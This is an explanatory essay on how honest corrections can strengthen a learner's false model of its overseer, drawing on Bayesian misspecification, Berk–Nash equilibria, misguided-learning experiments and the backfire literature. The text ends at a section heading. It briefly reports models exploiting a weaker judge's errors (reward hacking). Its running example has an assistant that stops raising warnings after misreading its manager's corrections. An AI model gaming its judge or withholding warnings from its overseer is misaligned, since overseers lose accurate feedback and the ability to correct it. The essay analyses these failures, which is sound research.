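# When honest corrections strengthen a learner's wrong model of its overseer

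## What a learner assumes about the person correcting it

A learner may be an employee, a pupil, a robot or a language model. Its overseer is the person who corrects it and whose wishes it ought to serve. The learner has to work out what each correction shows about the overseer. Corrections usually help, but even honest ones can mislead a learner that starts with a wrong idea of when and why its overseer corrects anyone. In some cases, each new correction makes the learner surer of something false.

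For example, a manager might have a new assistant that reads draft plans and warns of problems. Some of the warnings are mistaken, such as when a budget that looked overspent is fine or a clause that looked missing is on the next page. The manager likes to hear warnings and objects only to the false ones, which he accurately corrects each time. But the assistant assumes that people who welcome criticism take it quietly and that people who dislike it push back. It therefore takes every correction as a sign that the manager dislikes criticism, and after a few of them it stops raising problems at all.

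The remark "the budget is fine" describes a budget, so an assistant can use it to infer what the manager wants only by assuming how likely managers with different goals would be to say it. This assumption is the learner's feedback model, written P(feedback | goal), which means "the probability of this feedback, given this goal". The learner needs a feedback model even when the manager states the goal plainly. If the manager says "I welcome criticism", the assistant still has to judge how often people who hate criticism say the same thing out of politeness.

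### From feedback to belief

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a learner should combine a feedback model with what it already believes:

P(goal | feedback) = P(feedback | goal) × P(goal) / P(feedback)

P(goal) is the prior, the learner's confidence in a goal before the feedback arrives. P(feedback | goal) is the likelihood, which comes from the feedback model. The left-hand side is the posterior, the learner's confidence afterwards. The denominator only rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to one. The rule also implies that the new odds between two goals equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods. If the feedback model makes the feedback three times as probable under one goal as under the other, the odds in favour of the first goal triple, even if that ratio is wrong.

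However long a learner watches its overseer, it cannot infer what the overseer wants without some assumption about how those wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person's behaviour into a reward function (what the person wants) and a "planner" (whatever turns those wants into actions). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and output the observed behaviour. Someone who pursues a goal perfectly also acts exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst action for achieving it. A preference for simple explanations does not help much, because such degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit. The theorem concerns a learner with no assumptions about planners, which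 nobody would build, so its practical force is narrower than it sounds. It does show that the assumption has to come from outside the data, and that the data alone will not reveal a bad one.

### The Boltzmann and Bradley–Terry formulas

The assumption that most researchers make is Boltzmann rationality: people choose options with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. If a person picks option c from a set C, and r(c) is the option's value to that person, then

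P(c | r) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, call it an "inverse temperature", so the temperature is 1/β. At a very high temperature (β near zero), the person chooses almost at random, and as the temperature falls towards zero, the person almost always picks the best option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the Boltzmann formula as the distribution that adds the least to the single assumption that people's choices are, on average, within some fixed distance of the best available.

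With only two options, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β·r(1)) leaves

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(1) − r(2)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise preferences into scores. The probability of each choice depends only on the difference in value between the two options. With a difference of 1, the person picks the better option 73% of the time at β = 1 and 88% of the time at β = 2.

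Suppose a robot can cross a room over a rug or around it, and its owner picks the path around. The robot considers two possible goals. If the owner wants to protect the rug, the path around is worth 1 and the path over it is worth 0. If the owner only wants speed, the values are reversed. The robot starts out 20% confident that the rug matters. If it assumes β = 2, the owner's choice has a likelihood of 0.88 under the first goal and 0.12 under the second, and the robot's confidence rises to about 65%. If it assumes β = 1, the same choice raises its confidence only to about 40%. Whether the robot now thinks the rug probably matters therefore depends on its assumed value of β, which the owner never supplied.

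*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the two-option formula to train game-playing programs and simulated robots from people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. It added the assumption that the person has a 10% chance of answering at random. This caps the predicted chance of the expected answer at 95%, whereas the unadjusted formula makes a mistake about two very unequal clips almost impossible. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the formula as the standard model and notes that developers usually hold β fixed, which amounts to treating all human error as random noise of constant strength.

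### Corrections and commands as choices

People usually teach a robot by showing it how to do a job, pushing its arm aside, or hitting the off switch, and rarely by choosing between two clips. Jeon and colleagues argued that one formula can cover all of these, and called the approach reward-rational choice. The learner has to specify the options the person was choosing among, though the person often doesn't think of them as options. It also has to specify a "grounding", which maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. It can then put the values of those behaviours into the Boltzmann formula.

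| What the person does | Options the learner assumes | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips | The two clips | The behaviour in each clip |
| Demonstrates a task | Everything the person could have demonstrated | The demonstrated behaviour |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new point |
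| Praises or scolds | Praise; scolding | What the robot did; what the person had expected it to do |
| Switches the robot off | Off; doing nothing | The robot stops and stays put; the robot carries on |

A machine can learn from being switched off if it takes into account that the person could have left the button alone. It can then treat the press as a comparison in which the person preferred stopping at that point to carrying on, and apply the Bradley–Terry formula to it. The obvious way to interpret praise and scolding may be wrong. A programmer might enter them as +1 and −1 and have the machine add up its score, but Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how its performance compared with their expectations. A scolding for decent work may mean only that the person had expected better.

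Ratings on a longer scale need a slightly more complex model. *MAVRL* (2026), a method for learning from several kinds of feedback, uses an ordered logit model, in which better behaviour is more likely to pass each cut-off on the scale. It gives stop commands a separate likelihood based on when the person intervenes. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) stays closer to the original scheme and treats demonstrations, comparisons and halts as Boltzmann-rational choices.

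The list of options the person chose from is the weak point, because the learner usually has to guess it. Suppose a person demonstrates a long way round to the kitchen because the hall door is locked. A robot that counts the hall among the options will conclude that the person dislikes the hall. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examined such mismatches and found that some do serious damage, while under certain conditions the expected loss is zero. Jeon and colleagues warned that a robot with a wrong model of people may learn a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

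### Honest feedback and the ways it can fail

Honest feedback here means feedback that reports the overseer's real judgement, even if that judgement is mistaken. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the same distinction in a formal setting, where a referee who gives the answer they believe most likely to be true counts as honest even when the answer is wrong. The manager's correction was honest if they misread the budget and told the assistant in good faith that it was fine, but not if they saw the overspend and denied it to avoid embarrassment.

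A feedback model is misspecified when no setting of it matches how the feedback really comes about. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, give a precise version. Let Q(·|a) be the true distribution of feedback after the learner takes action a, and let Q_θ(·|a) be the distribution that the learner predicts under parameter setting θ. The learner's model is misspecified if, for some action a,

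min over θ of D_KL(Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a)) > 0.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how badly one distribution predicts data from another, and it is zero only when the two agree. Here it is above zero even for the learner's best available model of its overseer, which means that even this model gets something wrong.

The assistant's account is misspecified because it allows for only two kinds of manager, one who seldom pushes back and one who often does, and assumes that neither kind's pushback depends on whether the warning was true. The real manager objects only to false warnings. If the assistant had considered this third kind of manager, even as an unlikely possibility, the mixture of thanks and corrections would gradually have raised its confidence in the correct account. Because the correct account isn't among the possibilities it considers, a Bayesian learner of this sort settles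 on whichever setting fits least badly as evidence accumulates, and that setting may include a false belief about what the overseer wants.

The learner's own actions can make the problem worse. Xu and colleagues describe a loop in which a learner acts on a flawed model, its actions determine what data it sees, and those data support the model. For example, an assistant that has stopped giving warnings never finds out that people would have thanked it for a good one.

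An honest correction can then miss its purpose in three ways, which are easy to confuse from the outside.

A learner ignores a correction when its feedback model makes the correction equally probable under every goal it considers, because the likelihood ratio is then 1 and the posterior equals the prior. Laidlaw and Dragan give an example that uses observed behaviour instead of a correction. A person walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. A Boltzmann model that takes the person's goal as known and treats each day's choice as independent of the last still predicts with high confidence that the person will take route B on the fifth day.

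A correction may move the learner's beliefs towards something false. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) mention people who steer a robotic arm with controls they have not mastered. The robot takes their clumsy movements as deliberate and infers the wrong goal. As people get used to the controls, their movements improve, and the robot's estimate may improve too.

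A correction may also entrench an error. This happens when honest feedback makes the learner more confident in a false belief about the overseer, and more of the same feedback does not undo the increase. The manager's assistant is in this position because each further correction of a false warning strengthens the same false belief.

When an assistant repeats a mistake after a correction, it is often impossible to determine from its behaviour alone whether it ignored the correction or misread it. To establish entrenchment, an experimenter has to measure the learner's confidence in its wrong model of the overseer before and after the feedback, then continue the feedback, and few experiments do all of this. Continued feedback is necessary because a rise in confidence after one correction is equally consistent with a wrong lesson that the next few corrections would have fixed.

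### Three ways of training AI systems on human judgement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's outputs. Developers train a second model on these comparisons to predict which output people will prefer, then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Developers still pay people to make such comparisons. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card*, for example, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers.

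In an assistance game, a human and a machine act in the same world for the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward is, so the machine must learn it from what the human does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced these games under the name CIRL. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used an explicit model of human behaviour to train an assistant for building houses in the video game Minecraft. When a player broke one block of a wall that the assistant had built too high, the assistant inferred the intended height and removed the other surplus blocks.

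*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, in which two AI agents argue over a question in short turns before a human judge and earn reward only by winning, on the theory that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a weaker language model as the judge. It found that when a critic challenged a model's mathematical solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors less than one trained with the judge but no critic.

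## How corrections can raise confidence in a wrong belief

The assistant that took every correction as a sign of dislike had never considered a manager who objects only to false warnings. But even an assistant that considers this possibility, and correctly understands how such a manager behaves, can draw the wrong conclusion from honest corrections if it overrates its own accuracy.

### Ten rounds with the manager

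Suppose 60% of the assistant's warnings are false. The manager wants accuracy, so he corrects those 60% and thanks the assistant for the rest. The assistant believes that only 10% of its warnings are false, and it can't check them itself. It thinks its manager either wants accuracy and would correct only the false 10%, or dislikes criticism and would object to 80% of warnings, true or not. It starts out 10% confident that he dislikes criticism.

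| What the manager does | Probability if he wants accuracy | Probability if he dislikes criticism | Effect on the odds of "dislikes criticism" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the warning | 0.10 | 0.80 | × 8 |
| Accepts the warning | 0.90 | 0.20 | × 2/9 |

The odds start at 1 to 9. One correction moves them to 8 to 9, which is a confidence of 47%, and a second correction in a row raises that to 88%. If the manager then accepts a warning, it falls back to 61%. After ten rounds with six corrections and four acceptances, in any order, the odds are

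(1/9) × 8⁶ × (2/9)⁴ ≈ 71,

and the assistant is 98.6% sure that the manager dislikes criticism.

Now give the assistant its true error rate and change nothing else. It expects an accuracy-minded manager to correct 60% of its warnings, so a correction multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, and an acceptance multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, or 1/2. The same ten rounds give

(1/9) × (4/3)⁶ × (1/2)⁴ ≈ 0.039,

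a confidence of 3.8%. The manager behaved identically in both cases. The assistant's only mistake was about itself, but because it thought its own errors were rare, it needed some other explanation for all the corrections, and the manager's character was the only one it had.

Luck matters over so few rounds. Four corrections in ten would have left the misinformed assistant with 5% confidence in the false belief, and five would have raised that to 66%. If the manager corrects each warning with 60% probability, the assistant has an 83% chance of favouring the false belief after ten rounds and about a 99% chance after fifty, so more honest feedback makes the assistant more likely to be wrong.

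### The drift condition and Berk's theorem

Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into a sum. After each round the assistant adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio to its log-odds, and over many rounds the average addition approaches its expected value. Using natural logarithms, the expected addition for the misinformed assistant is

0.6 × ln(8) + 0.4 × ln(2/9) ≈ +0.65 per round,

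and for the assistant that knows its error rate it is

0.6 × ln(4/3) + 0.4 × ln(1/2) ≈ −0.10 per round.

The sign of this drift decides which belief wins. In general, let q(x) be the true probability of feedback x, f(x) the probability that the false belief assigns to it, and g(x) the probability under the rival belief. Confidence in the false belief grows without limit, relative to the rival, whenever

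Σ q(x) × ln( f(x) / g(x) ) > 0.

The condition does not include the prior, so a sceptical prior only delays the result, and not by much. If the assistant had started with odds of a million to one against the false belief, a drift of 0.65 per round would have brought them to even in about 21 rounds. Because this assistant expects corrections either 10% or 80% of the time, it will in the long run conclude that the overseer dislikes criticism if the true correction rate is above 42%.

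The drift of 0.65 is also the difference between two Kullback–Leibler divergences, each measured from the true correction rate of 60%. The accuracy hypothesis predicts a rate of 10%, and its divergence is 0.75. The dislike hypothesis predicts 80%, and its divergence is 0.10. Both predictions are wrong, but 80% is closer to the true rate.

Berk proved the general result in 1966, and Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) restate it in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* for a learner with a finite list of candidate processes, which may not include the true one. The result assumes that the observations are independent draws from the true process, that every candidate allows for every possible observation, and that the learner gives each candidate some prior probability. With probability one, a Bayesian learner's beliefs then settle on the candidate with the smallest divergence from the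 truth, or on the group of candidates that tie for it. If the true process is on the list, its divergence is zero and the learner finds it. If it is missing, the learner still becomes certain, but of the best available predictor. A hypothesis can predict fairly well how often a manager makes corrections while being quite wrong about why.

Whether caution makes a learner safer depends on the kind of caution. A learner could discount each piece of evidence by raising its likelihood ratio to some power below one. This slows the drift without changing its direction, and Bervoets and colleagues show that a rule of this kind ends up where ordinary Bayesian updating does. They get a better result from a learner that moves only part of the way from its old belief to the Bayesian one, and a smaller part each time. Its predictions converge on those of the best mixture of its candidate hypotheses. In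 the manager example, that mixture puts 71% on "dislikes criticism" and 29% on "wants accuracy", which predicts corrections exactly 60% of the time, matching the manager's actual rate. The assistant would still think he probably dislikes criticism, but it would never become certain of it.

### When the assistant stops warning

Berk's theorem assumes that observations keep coming from the same source whatever the learner does. This assumption fails for the assistant, because the manager can correct only the warnings it gives. Suppose the assistant stops giving warnings once it is more than 50% sure that the manager dislikes criticism. Two corrections at the start are enough to make the misinformed assistant stop. After that it receives no corrections, which is what it would expect with either kind of manager, so its confidence stays at 88%.

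The assistant that knows its true error rate can also fall silent, but it would take eight corrections in a row at the start. Its chance of ever reaching 50% confidence in the false belief is at most one in nine, because its odds on that belief do not grow on average (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 1). If both assistants fell silent, they would look the same to the manager. He could tell them apart by persuading them to resume their warnings, since the well-informed assistant would gradually recover and the misinformed one would become surer of its mistake.

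Economists call the resting points of such loops Berk–Nash equilibria, a concept Esponda and Pouzo (2016) introduced in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, each player acts in the best way given a belief, and that belief puts all its weight on the candidate models closest to the truth. Closeness is again measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it now depends on the player's actions, because these affect what the player observes. The silent assistant is in a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Silence is its best action given its belief, and as long as it is silent, no other belief would predict the manager's behaviour better. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if the behaviour of such learners settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

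The learner need not settle on one action. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) showed in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that beliefs come to concentrate on the models that best fit the mixture of actions taken so far. In some cases the learner keeps switching between actions forever, but the share of time it spends on each approaches a limit. In others, even the shares keep changing.

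A learner can also get stuck on a wrong belief despite receiving plenty of feedback. One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, based on a story told by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, concerns an instructor who praises or criticises a student's performance and then watches the student perform again. The two performances are actually independent, so a good one is usually followed by a worse one and a bad one by a better one, whatever the instructor says. The instructor does not allow for this and assumes that the second performance equals the first, plus some effect of the praise or criticism, plus noise. Being insincere also hurts him, and bigger lies hurt him more.

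If he begins by honestly praising every above-average performance and criticising the rest, students will on average do 0.8 standard deviations worse after praise and 0.8 better after criticism. He concludes that criticism works and starts to criticise fairly good performances as well. How far he goes depends on how much he minds being insincere. If he minds criticising a performance one standard deviation above average as much as he minds a two-deviation drop in the student's next performance, the model has an equilibrium in which he criticises everything up to 0.88 deviations above average, or about 81% of all performances. He then believes that criticism raises performance by 0.33 deviations and that praise lowers it by 1.43. Neither has any effect, but he will keep believing this however many more students he teaches.

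### Self-defeating learning

An assistant that kept giving warnings would at least have a clue that something was wrong. It would be certain that its manager objects to 80% of warnings but would count objections to only 60%, and over a hundred warnings that gap is five standard deviations. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, describe learners who get no such clue, because their own mistakes make the results match their beliefs.

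Heidhues and colleagues' main example is a team member who overrates his own ability. The team does worse than he expects, and because he does not doubt himself, he concludes that his teammates are less talented or lazier than he had thought. He takes more control, which lowers the team's performance, and he blames his teammates for that too. The researchers link this to what management writers call the "set-up-to-fail syndrome", in which a manager who is disappointed in a subordinate supervises more closely and assigns duller work. The subordinate loses motivation and does poorer work, which confirms the manager's opinion.

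In the simplest version of their model, the average output is

a + φ − L(e − φ).

Here a is the person's ability, and φ is something he has to learn about, such as how cooperative a partner is. His action e might be how much he defers to the partner. The best action matches φ, and the function L gives the output lost when his action doesn't match it. The person overestimates his ability and is certain of that estimate, and he uses Bayes' rule correctly to learn about φ.

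For example, suppose the true values of a and φ are both zero. The person overrates his ability by 3 points, and each point of mismatch between his action and φ reduces output by half a point. He starts with the correct belief about his partner and acts on it, expecting an output of 3, but gets 0. He can explain this result if φ is −2, since 3 − 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. If he could not change his action, his belief would stay at −2, and his mistake about his partner would do no harm.

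But he can change how he treats the partner, and he now acts as if the partner's φ were −2. This creates a real mismatch and lowers his output to −1, when he had expected +1. If he keeps each action up long enough to learn from it, his estimate falls to −3.3, then to −4.2, and eventually approaches −6, so being free to act on what he learned triples his error. At −6 he expects an output of −3 and gets it, because his treatment of the partner now lowers his output by 3 points.

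Higher stakes make his error larger. If each point of mismatch lowered output by three-quarters of a point, his estimate would end at −12. When a wrong action does more damage, the person has more bad results to explain, and he can explain them only by lowering his estimate of his partner further. Heidhues and colleagues prove that this holds for a wide class of output functions.

A person who underrates himself by 3 points fares much better. With the original half-point penalty, surprisingly good results at first lead him to greatly overestimate his partner, at +6. Acting on that estimate then produces disappointing results, which bring it down to +2, where he loses only 1 point of output. In the model, the lasting loss from underconfidence can never exceed the underconfidence, while the loss from overconfidence can be any multiple of the overconfidence.

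The overconfident person has little reason to suspect an error. Once his beliefs have settled, he predicts his average output correctly, and the random variation around it matches what he expects. His predictions hold up partly because he has stopped varying his behaviour. If someone made him keep alternating between two actions, he would mispredict the difference between their results, and enough data would expose the mistake.

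Overconfidence does not always lead to such a spiral. If output depends only on the team's total ability and on how hard the person works, he can overrate himself and underrate his teammates by the same amount, get the total right, and choose the right amount of effort. The spiral arises when the best action depends separately on the other person's qualities, as when someone decides how much work to delegate. This applies to the manager's assistant, because its decision to speak up depends on its opinion of the manager, and its opinion of itself is fixed.

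### A laboratory test

The most questionable assumption in the model is that people never revise their opinion of themselves. In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022) tested the theory without imposing that assumption. They gave 171 men, mostly students at the University of Bonn, an intelligence test and asked them a week later how they thought they had ranked. Seventy-nine overestimated their rank (by about 30 percentile points on average), 79 underestimated it, and 13 had it right.

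Each man then played six rounds of a guessing game. In each round he had four attempts to guess a hidden whole number between −10 and 10. After each guess he saw a score, which was higher if he had ranked well on the test, if the hidden number was large and if his guess was close to it. He had tables showing which combinations of rank and hidden number would produce each score, so anyone who knew his true rank could find the number after one guess. A man who overrated himself would see a lower score than he expected, and he could blame either his rank or the number.

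The overconfident men mostly blamed the number. The experimenters had told everyone to guess zero first, and on average the first guesses were on target. The overconfident men's second guesses were too low by 3.7, their third by 4.2 and their fourth by 4.5. The fall from the second guess to the fourth was statistically significant, but the step from the third to the fourth alone was not. Underconfident men's second guesses were too high by about 3.1, and the error shrank to about 1.6 by the fourth, as the theory predicts. Men who had judged their rank correctly found the number and stayed close to it.

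The same men also played control rounds, in which every later score was still based on the first guess, and they knew that these scores contained nothing new. In these rounds the overconfident men made the same large initial mistake, but their guesses did not drift further from the truth. Compared with the control, real feedback lowered their estimates by an extra 1.2 points between the second guess and the fourth. This comparison is the best evidence that the feedback itself caused the drift. It also shows that most of the total error came from misreading the first score, and that the self-reinforcing part was fairly small on a scale of 21 numbers.

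The overall effect was about 40% smaller than the model predicted because some men did revise their opinion of themselves. After the game, the average overestimate among the overconfident had fallen from 29 percentile points to 16.5, and 18% of them had their rank right, though almost 80% were still overconfident.

Götte and Kozakiewicz then ran the game with 155 new participants whose scores depended on a stranger's test result. Among those who overrated the stranger, final guesses were about 1.1 points closer to the number, and 27% ended up ranking the stranger correctly. Pride therefore explains only part of the effect, which matters for learners that have no pride, such as robots. The experiment is limited because participants received computed scores rather than corrections from a person, four guesses are too few to show what happens in the long run, and all the participants in the main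 experiment were men.

### When the same evidence should strengthen opposite beliefs

A learner can grow surer of its error after a correction without being irrational. Something similar happens in belief polarization, in which two people who disagree see the same evidence and both become more confident. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when this is the right response. Psychologists had long considered it irrational.

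One of their examples is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she becomes more confident that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white, so he becomes more confident that Jones is the better player. Neither has reasoned badly, since they differ only about who is playing white.

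Suppose two people agree on how everything in a situation is connected and disagree only about how likely the various starting facts are. If those facts can affect the evidence only through the disputed hypothesis, both people must shift their beliefs about the hypothesis in the same direction. They can properly shift in opposite directions if some other fact can affect the evidence by a separate route, as the choice of colours does in the chess game.

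Jern and colleagues applied this to a well-known 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study that found a deterrent effect and one that did not. Both groups came away with stronger views. Suppose Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime but thinks it only 20% likely that the experts agree with her. She also assumes that studies are 90% reliable when the experts' consensus is right and no better than a coin toss when it is wrong, because researchers tend to find what they expect. For her, conflicting studies are then evidence that the consensus is wrong, and therefore that the death penalty probably deters crime. Her confidence should rise from 80% to 88%. Bob, who has the opposite opinions, should go from 20% to 12%.

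This shows only that the participants could have been reasoning correctly, since nobody recorded what they assumed about researchers. Jern and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment, in which they controlled the assumptions. They showed 417 people a chart of how common four diseases were, followed by two contradictory test results for a patient, and asked which of two classes the patient's disease belonged to. Probability theory implied that people should become surer of their first answer in one condition and less sure in another.

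People moved in the predicted directions, but far from uniformly, which gives the theory modest support. When the experimenters also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of those who should have become surer did so, compared with 22% in a control condition where the results should have made no difference. Without that question, the most common response among people who should have become surer was to become less sure.

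The manager's two assistants are another example of this. They saw the same ten rounds, but one moved from 10% to 98.6% while the other moved to 3.8%, because they made different assumptions about how often the assistant's own errors caused corrections. Both applied Bayes' rule correctly, so the first assistant needed to doubt its assumption about its own accuracy rather than reason better from the same assumptions. A later section explains how a learner can come to doubt such an assumption.

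### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

People often keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. The classic demonstration is *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975), which reports two experiments, with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and then heard a score. The Changing Minds web page *Belief Perseverance* gives the possible scores as 10, 17 or 24 out of 25. The experimenters had decided in advance which score each participant would hear, and they later explained this to the participants in full.

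Even after the explanation, participants who had been told they did well still thought they were good at the task, and those who had been told they did badly still thought they were bad at it. In the second experiment, observers who watched the whole procedure, including the explanation, also kept their first impressions of the participants.

A fuller explanation worked much better. Ross and colleagues found that when the experimenters also described how first impressions tend to persist after the evidence for them is withdrawn, participants generally gave up their false beliefs about themselves. The experimenters withdrew a piece of evidence in both explanations, but in the fuller one they also told participants about a fault in how they were handling evidence. This is roughly the difference between correcting one of the assistant's warnings and telling it that most of its warnings are wrong.

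### The backfire effect and the failure to replicate it

In belief perseverance, a correction weakens a belief less than it should. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) reported in *When Corrections Fail* that a correction could even strengthen the belief it contradicted, which they called a "backfire effect".

In an experiment in the autumn of 2005, 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article about a speech by President George W. Bush. It quoted a real remark about the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students' version also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. All the students then said how far they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

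Among conservatives, 64% of those who had read the correction agreed, compared with 32% of those who had not. Among everyone else, agreement was lower for those who had read it, at 13% compared with 22%. The sample contained only 33 conservatives, so the 64% and 32% figures are each based on a couple of dozen people at most.

Nyhan and Reifler argued that distrust of the press alone didn't explain the conservatives' response, because people who distrust a source should ignore it, and these readers moved towards the false claim. They suggested that readers mentally argued against the correction and came up with new reasons for their original view. Bayes' rule supports their point about distrust, since a correction from a source that the reader thinks worthless has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so shouldn't change the reader's confidence. By the same rule, a correction raises confidence in the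 claim it denies only if the reader thinks the correction is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. A reader might think this if they believed that the press denies whatever is true and embarrassing.

The effect soon failed to replicate. In the spring of 2006 Nyhan and Reifler ran a simplified version of the Iraq experiment in a new study of 197 students, and this time the correction made conservatives more likely to accept that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Attributing the article to the *New York Times* or to Fox News made no detectable difference. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan counted a backfire in two of the five experiments he and Reifler had run.

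Larger studies then found little evidence of the effect. Poynter (2016) reported on an early version of work by the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, who had shown corrections on 36 topics to 8,100 people. Only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017) covers the expanded project, which included five experiments, more than 10,100 people and 52 polarized issues chosen because backfire seemed most likely on them. No correction reliably backfired. According to figures in Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved the accuracy of beliefs on 85% of the issues for liberals, 96% for moderates and 83% for conservatives.

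Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) noted in their research review, *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, that recent studies had failed to find backfire even in conditions where theory favoured it, and that researchers now disputed whether it existed. Nyhan has since described backfire effects as extremely rare in practice. The evidence now strongly suggests that correcting factual claims about politics usually helps a little.

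### How persistence differs from backfire

False beliefs can last for years without any backfire. Suppose someone is 30% confident in a false claim, hears a politician repeat it and becomes 70% confident. If a correction then lowers their confidence to 50%, the false belief has persisted, because they are still more confident than before the politician spoke. But the correction worked, because they would otherwise have stayed at 70%. It would have backfired only if they had ended above 70%.

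Nyhan offers several explanations for why false beliefs persist. The effects of corrections fade, while politicians and the media keep repeating the false claim. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he had been born in the United States, but by 2012 the share who accepted it had fallen back to its earlier level. Corrections also fail to reach the people who need them. In the weeks before the 2016 American election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

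The failure to replicate backfire is less relevant to the manager's assistant than it might appear, because the backfire experiments measured belief in the corrected claim, such as whether Iraq had weapons. The assistant may accept at once that the budget is fine and still be wrong about the person who told it so. People can likewise accept a fact while drawing their own conclusions about its source. Nyhan cites studies in which people updated their factual beliefs but doubted the credibility of what they had learned, or assigned blame for the facts in a way that suited their politics.

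## Literal and pedagogic readings of what a person does

A cook making dinner alone chops an onion the quickest way, but may slow down and exaggerate each cut when a child is watching. Anyone who learns by watching has to judge whether an action is meant to teach or only to get the job done, because an action meant to teach carries more information.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens when a robot misjudges whether a person is trying to teach it. They call a person literal if she acts only to get a good result, and pedagogic if she chooses her actions to teach the robot what she wants. A literal robot assumes people are literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes they are teaching it. Some researchers call a pedagogic robot "pragmatic" instead.

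### A walk on the pavement

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot knows it may walk on the pavement and watches its owner walk somewhere to work out whether it may also walk on the grass. An owner who forbids the grass takes the pavement, whether she is literal or pedagogic. A literal owner who allows the grass has no reason to prefer either route, so she takes each half the time. A pedagogic owner who allows the grass always walks on it, to show the robot that this is allowed.

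Suppose the robot starts with no opinion either way and sees its owner take the pavement once.

| | Chance of pavement if she forbids the grass | Chance of pavement if she allows it | Robot's confidence that she forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Pedagogic robot | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the owner is in fact literal and allows the grass, there is a 50% chance that a single walk will make the pedagogic robot wrongly certain that she forbids it. Bayes' rule cannot undo this, because the robot's odds on "she allows the grass" are now zero and stay at zero whatever likelihood ratio multiplies them. Even seeing the owner stroll across the lawn the next day doesn't help. The robot assumes that an owner who forbids the grass would never walk on it, and it has already ruled out that she allows it, so the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero and the rule gives no answer.

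The opposite mistake, reading a pedagogic owner literally, corrects itself over repeated walks. If the owner forbids the grass, a literal robot gives that a probability of only 2/3 after one walk, which is too low. But she takes the pavement every time, which doubles the robot's odds with each walk, and after five walks the probability is 97%. If she allows the grass, she walks on it, and the robot learns immediately that it is allowed.

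A sensible designer would avoid absolute certainty by allowing for slips. Suppose both robots assume that a person who means to take one particular route takes the other 1% of the time. The owner is literal and allows the grass, but she slightly prefers the pavement and takes it on 60% of her walks. Each pavement walk multiplies the pedagogic robot's odds on "she forbids the grass" by 99, and each grass walk divides them by 99. After six pavement walks and four grass walks, the odds are about 9,800 to 1 in favour of the false belief, and on average they keep growing with further walks. This is entrenchment, and it happens even though nobody has done anything misleading.

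After the same ten walks, the literal robot favours the truth by about 100,000 to 1, because a walk on the grass is strong evidence against a ban, while a walk on the pavement is weak evidence for one. But it would also settle on the false belief if the owner took the pavement more than about 85% of the time.

### The proof, and what it leaves open

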